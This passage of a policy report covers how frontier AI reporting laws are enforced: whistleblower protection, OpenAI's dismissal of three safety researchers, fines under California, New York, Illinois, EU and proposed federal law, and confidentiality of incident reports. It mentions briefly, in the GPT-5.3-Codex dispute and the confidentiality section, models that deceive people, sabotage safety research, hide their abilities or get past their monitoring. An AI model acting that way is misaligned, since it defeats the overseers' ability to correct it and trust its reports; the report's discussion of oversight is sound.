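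Criminal penalties would partly make up for this weakness. Scher guesses that they would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, mostly because people and investors tend to obey the law. The paper calls this figure speculative. A regulator enforcing a reporting duty can tolerate small omissions if the overall picture is roughly right, so routine records, occasional interviews and protection for whistleblowers may be enough.

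### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator that a report is false, or which records to ask for, and whistleblowing intrudes on colleagues far less than constant monitoring does. But employees of AI companies have had reasons to stay quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter about confidentiality agreements. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared came from acts that were still legal.

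SB 53 partly closes that gap in California. As Kodama and Chen explain, a frontier developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. Contracts can't forbid such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

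Other employees in California have narrower protection under the state's general labor law, which covers reports that an employer has broken a statute or regulation. An engineer who knew that a company had understated its research automation would have a weak case, since no statute requires companies to disclose that figure. SB 53 does forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer would have a stronger case if the company had used the figure in such a statement.

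Both California laws also limit who may receive the report. They cover disclosures to government authorities, to superiors and to colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco with an American contract can also report through the AI Office's online tool, but would have to rely mainly on the company's promise and California law for protection.

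The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for whistleblowers nationwide. According to IFP, it covers reports about AI security vulnerabilities, violations of the law, and dangers to public safety, public health or national security.

Scher proposes adding rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The same percentages would achieve much less under SB 53. Even the maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, would yield a reward of only $100,000 to $300,000, which is small next to the shares that Kokotajlo risked.

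Protection also depends on proving why an employer dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed the executive for discriminating against a colleague, which the executive denies. Outsiders have almost no way to tell which account is right.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

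The same problem arose when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking information to the press and say they believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

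Wang's case involved an executive's email account that she had been given access to for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said in an internal memo that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question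 the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But OpenAI has not made the specific violations public, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, outside reviewers will get less candid answers even if OpenAI keeps its promise to give them access similar to an employee's.

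SB 53 might not have helped Korbak or Balesni, because it doesn't protect conversations with METR. It could cover concerns that either had raised with a manager, but they would still have to show that they were dismissed because of those concerns. Lawmakers could let employees report to approved outside evaluators as well, and require companies to state in writing what staff may share with those evaluators. Companies could still punish the theft of secrets, and employees would know the rules before they spoke.

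## What happens when a report is late, false or missing?

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of its reporting law, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. Even a modest fine may be enough to make a company publish a required document, because a missing one is easy to notice. The same fine does much less to deter a company from reporting a false figure or hiding a training run, because the company may well not be caught.

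### Penalties, and who can impose them

Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer faces a penalty if it doesn't publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, doesn't report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. New York's final text, the State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), covers the same failures but raises the maximum penalty after a first violation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same amounts as New York and adds a penalty for skipping the annual audit.

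| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Operating without registration | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No registration duty | State Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day | State Attorney General; the financial services department for the daily fine |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027, with the main duties from 2028) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day | State Attorney General; the state emergency agency for the daily fine |
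| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No registration duty | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | $1 million per violation per day | $10,000 a day | US Attorney General, or state attorneys general who have opted in |

Article 101 of the AI Act sets the EU's maximum fine. The same maximum applies to developers that give the Commission misleading answers to a formal request for information or refuse to let it evaluate a model.

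All three state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must therefore report incidents but isn't subject to those penalties if it fails to. The FRONTIER Act's penalty would apply to frontier developers of any size.

State penalties also depend on how a court counts violations. Suppose a large developer releases a model without the required report, skips two quarterly risk summaries and fails to report an incident. If a court counts these as four violations, the maximum penalty is $4 million in California. In New York it could be $10 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others), but the company might argue that a "subsequent" violation is one that follows an earlier penalty. The New York text doesn't settle this. The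 U.S. House of Representatives text explicitly counts each day separately, so an incident report ten days late could bring a penalty of up to $10 million.

State attorneys general who opted in to receive reports under the FRONTIER Act could also sue under it. They would normally have to notify the US Attorney General first, and a federal case over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

Legislators in California and New York cut the fines sharply before the laws were final. Amendments to California's bill reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). New York's fines were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the remaining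 stakes "modest" and says the governor pushed the penalties down.

### Honest mistakes

All three states excuse a company's false statement about catastrophic risk if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely repeats a claim that any competent engineer would have questioned, the statement may not count as reasonable.

The exception covers only statements, so it doesn't protect a company that honestly but wrongly believes it has nothing to publish. The company in the earlier compute example had one estimate just below the 10^26 FLOP threshold and one just above it. Suppose it has more than $500 million in revenue, sincerely relies on the lower estimate and publishes no framework. If a court later accepts the higher estimate, the company has failed to publish a required document, and its good faith is not a defense. It could only argue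 that the violation wasn't severe.

The EU is more lenient with this company. The Commission can fine a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and its guidelines accept compute estimates accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that documented a careful estimate should avoid a fine even if the estimate turned out to be wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would treat false statements differently depending on the type of report. In the public report on a new model, a company would break the law only if it *knowingly* gave a false impression, and it would have the good-faith exception as well. That rule doesn't cover incident reports or quarterly risk summaries, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on the general federal law against knowingly lying to the government, or argue that a false report doesn't count as a report at all. False information in a registration statement would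 cost the company $10,000 a day even if the error was innocent, so a mistake about who owns 5 percent of the company could be more expensive than one about whether its model is dangerous.

### When does a fine deter?

If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it from hiding something when:

chance of detection × fine > gain from hiding

Suppose a company has a turnover of $50 billion, and concealing a problem would let it release a model early and earn an extra $100 million. The table compares three penalties at their maximum.

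| Penalty | Fine | Expected fine at a 50% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to outweigh $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | $500,000 | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million a day for 180 days | $180 million | $90 million | More than 56% |
| 3 percent of turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million | More than 6.7% |

The company takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so a single state fine hardly affects its decision. The daily fine comes close to deterring the company, and would deter it if the violation lasted more than 200 days. Only the EU's fine clearly exceeds the gain.

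The calculation assumes the best case for regulators, in which detection always leads to the maximum fine. If the regulator wins only half of the cases it detects, and the average fine is half the maximum, the expected amounts fall by another three-quarters, to $125,000 for the single fine, $22.5 million for the daily fine and $187.5 million for the EU fine. The EU fine would still deter this company, but not one that stood to gain $200 million.

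Some violations are much more likely to be detected than others. Anyone can notice, for instance, when a company hasn't published the yearly audit summary that Illinois requires. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs less than the maximum fine for a first violation, so a company that skipped the audit would save little and would almost certainly be caught. The small state fines are therefore a reasonably good deterrent against failing to publish required documents.

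Fines work poorly against concealed violations, such as a moderate understatement of training compute. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the expected 180-day fine falls to $9 million. Raising it back to $90 million would take either a fine of $1.8 billion or a 50 percent chance of detection. Better inspection is probably more practical, because courts and legislators may be unwilling to ruin a company over a reporting offense.

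A daily fine also gives a company that has already missed a deadline a reason to file quickly, because it saves up to $1 million for each day sooner that it comes forward. It would gain little by filing late if the law imposed only a single fine. A company that expects never to be caught will still stay quiet under a daily fine.

### Reputation, market access and personal liability

A company caught hiding a dangerous incident could lose customers, employees and investors, and these losses may well exceed any state fine. But an honest report can also damage a company's reputation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily, and California then sued it over the same events. Another company might conclude that silence is safer. This is one argument for keeping reports confidential, since companies would then risk less by reporting honestly.

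A company could also lose access to a market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that earns $10 billion a year in Europe would lose more than $800 million in sales for each month off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the ban on operating a frontier model without a current registration statement. A court order to stop operating a model should matter far more to a company than the $10,000 daily fine, which adds up to only $3.65 million a year.

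Executives may care more about their own liability than about the state penalties, which fall on the developer and not on its managers. Other laws can reach individuals. Florida, for example, sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Even if the company pays the legal costs, a chief executive can less easily dismiss a personal lawsuit as a business expense.

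### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

The FRONTIER Act's strongest sanction would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and a missing report would not be enough by itself.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too immediate. If a company received an order on March 1, it would have until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would lapse by April 15 at the latest. A final order could replace it for 90 days, and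 the Secretary could renew that order with a new finding each time.

Courts could hear only constitutional challenges until there was a final order. A company could therefore lose the use of its most valuable model for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. The bill's sponsors evidently judged that a catastrophe could happen faster than a court case. The drawback is that the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would hear the company's objections to the Secretary's own order. The time limits and a rule against issuing a second provisional order on the same facts reduce the danger of abuse.

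The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning or distilling the model. Fines for violations would be up to $10 million a day. The company in the earlier example takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the fine and keep operating. The threat of prison is more serious, because anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years.

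The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, without any such procedure, the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model. If the bill became law, a company could ask a court to block a similar demand based on such a risk.

### The cases so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against a model that deceives people,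 sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

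The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous.

If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably read the framework the way it says it did, the good-faith exception should protect its statements about compliance. That exception doesn't apply to a failure to follow the framework, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required. The argument for holding OpenAI to the stricter reading is fairly strong, because a company that writes its own rules has some responsibility for writing them clearly. But Midas worked from public documents, and a court might see evidence about the model's autonomy that outsiders haven't.

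Nolan reported at the time that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California later sued over the July incident under general laws. The Florida Attorney General says Florida's complaint is based on the state's consumer-protection statute and common law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using its general powers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency was investigating possible consumer-protection violations. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena compels a company to provide evidence and doesn't mean the company broke the law.

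None of these actions enforces a duty to report. New York and Illinois can't bring cases under their new laws until the laws take effect. In the EU, the AI Office made its first requests for information in August, but these were an early step. Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond.

Officials have used general consumer laws to act before the reporting laws were ready, but these are a poor replacement. They mostly cover what a company told the public or how it harmed people, so they may provide very little basis for a case against a company that hides a training run.

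### Who can read the reports?

The public can read a developer's framework and its reports on new models, except for any redactions. Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use go to officials in confidence. Illinois, like California and New York, exempts them from public-records requests, along with auditors' working papers and whistleblower reports.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made companies publish risk assessments for models they used internally, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amendments instead require companies to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, which only staff with a specific need may read.

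The office that receives a report is often not the one that can sue. In California, companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the reports to other agencies but doesn't have to. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider sending them to the Attorney General, and any it sends remain exempt from public-records law. In Illinois, companies send incident reports to both the Attorney General and the emergency agency, so an enforcement lawyer can compare a company's public claims with its confidential incident reports without waiting for another office to share them.

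The FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports and quarterly summaries to officials who need them, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. It would expressly exempt the assessments of the largest developers from the federal Freedom of Information Act. It would not expressly exempt incident reports or quarterly summaries, but the general exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of their content. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

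Companies have good reasons to want their reports kept confidential. An incident report might explain how a model got past its monitoring, and someone could use the same method before the company fixes the weakness. Lawyers are also likely to let engineers write more frankly if competitors and journalists won't read the report.

But secrecy prevents the kind of check that led to the Midas complaint. The group could compare OpenAI's framework with its report on the model because both were public. It couldn't check a confidential quarterly summary of risk from internal use, even if the summary contradicted what OpenAI had published. Outsiders can't enforce these laws either, because New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits over violations, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

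The public will learn about incidents mainly through anonymized annual summaries. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. California's Attorney General must also produce a yearly summary of whistleblower reports. The summaries will leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

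Even a count of reported incidents could be useful. If journalists know of three incidents that seem to meet the legal definition and the summary lists one, at least two are missing, either because companies didn't report them or because officials decided they didn't qualify. Readers couldn't tell which, but legislators could ask. A count of zero would be less informative, since it wouldn't rule out unreported incidents.

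States could make outside checking easier without releasing the reports. New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered large developers. They could add whether each company filed its latest quarterly summary on time, which would reveal nothing about its models. It is harder to do this for incident reports, because naming a company that filed one would reveal that it had an incident. A state could wait to publish the name until the company had had time to fix the problem.
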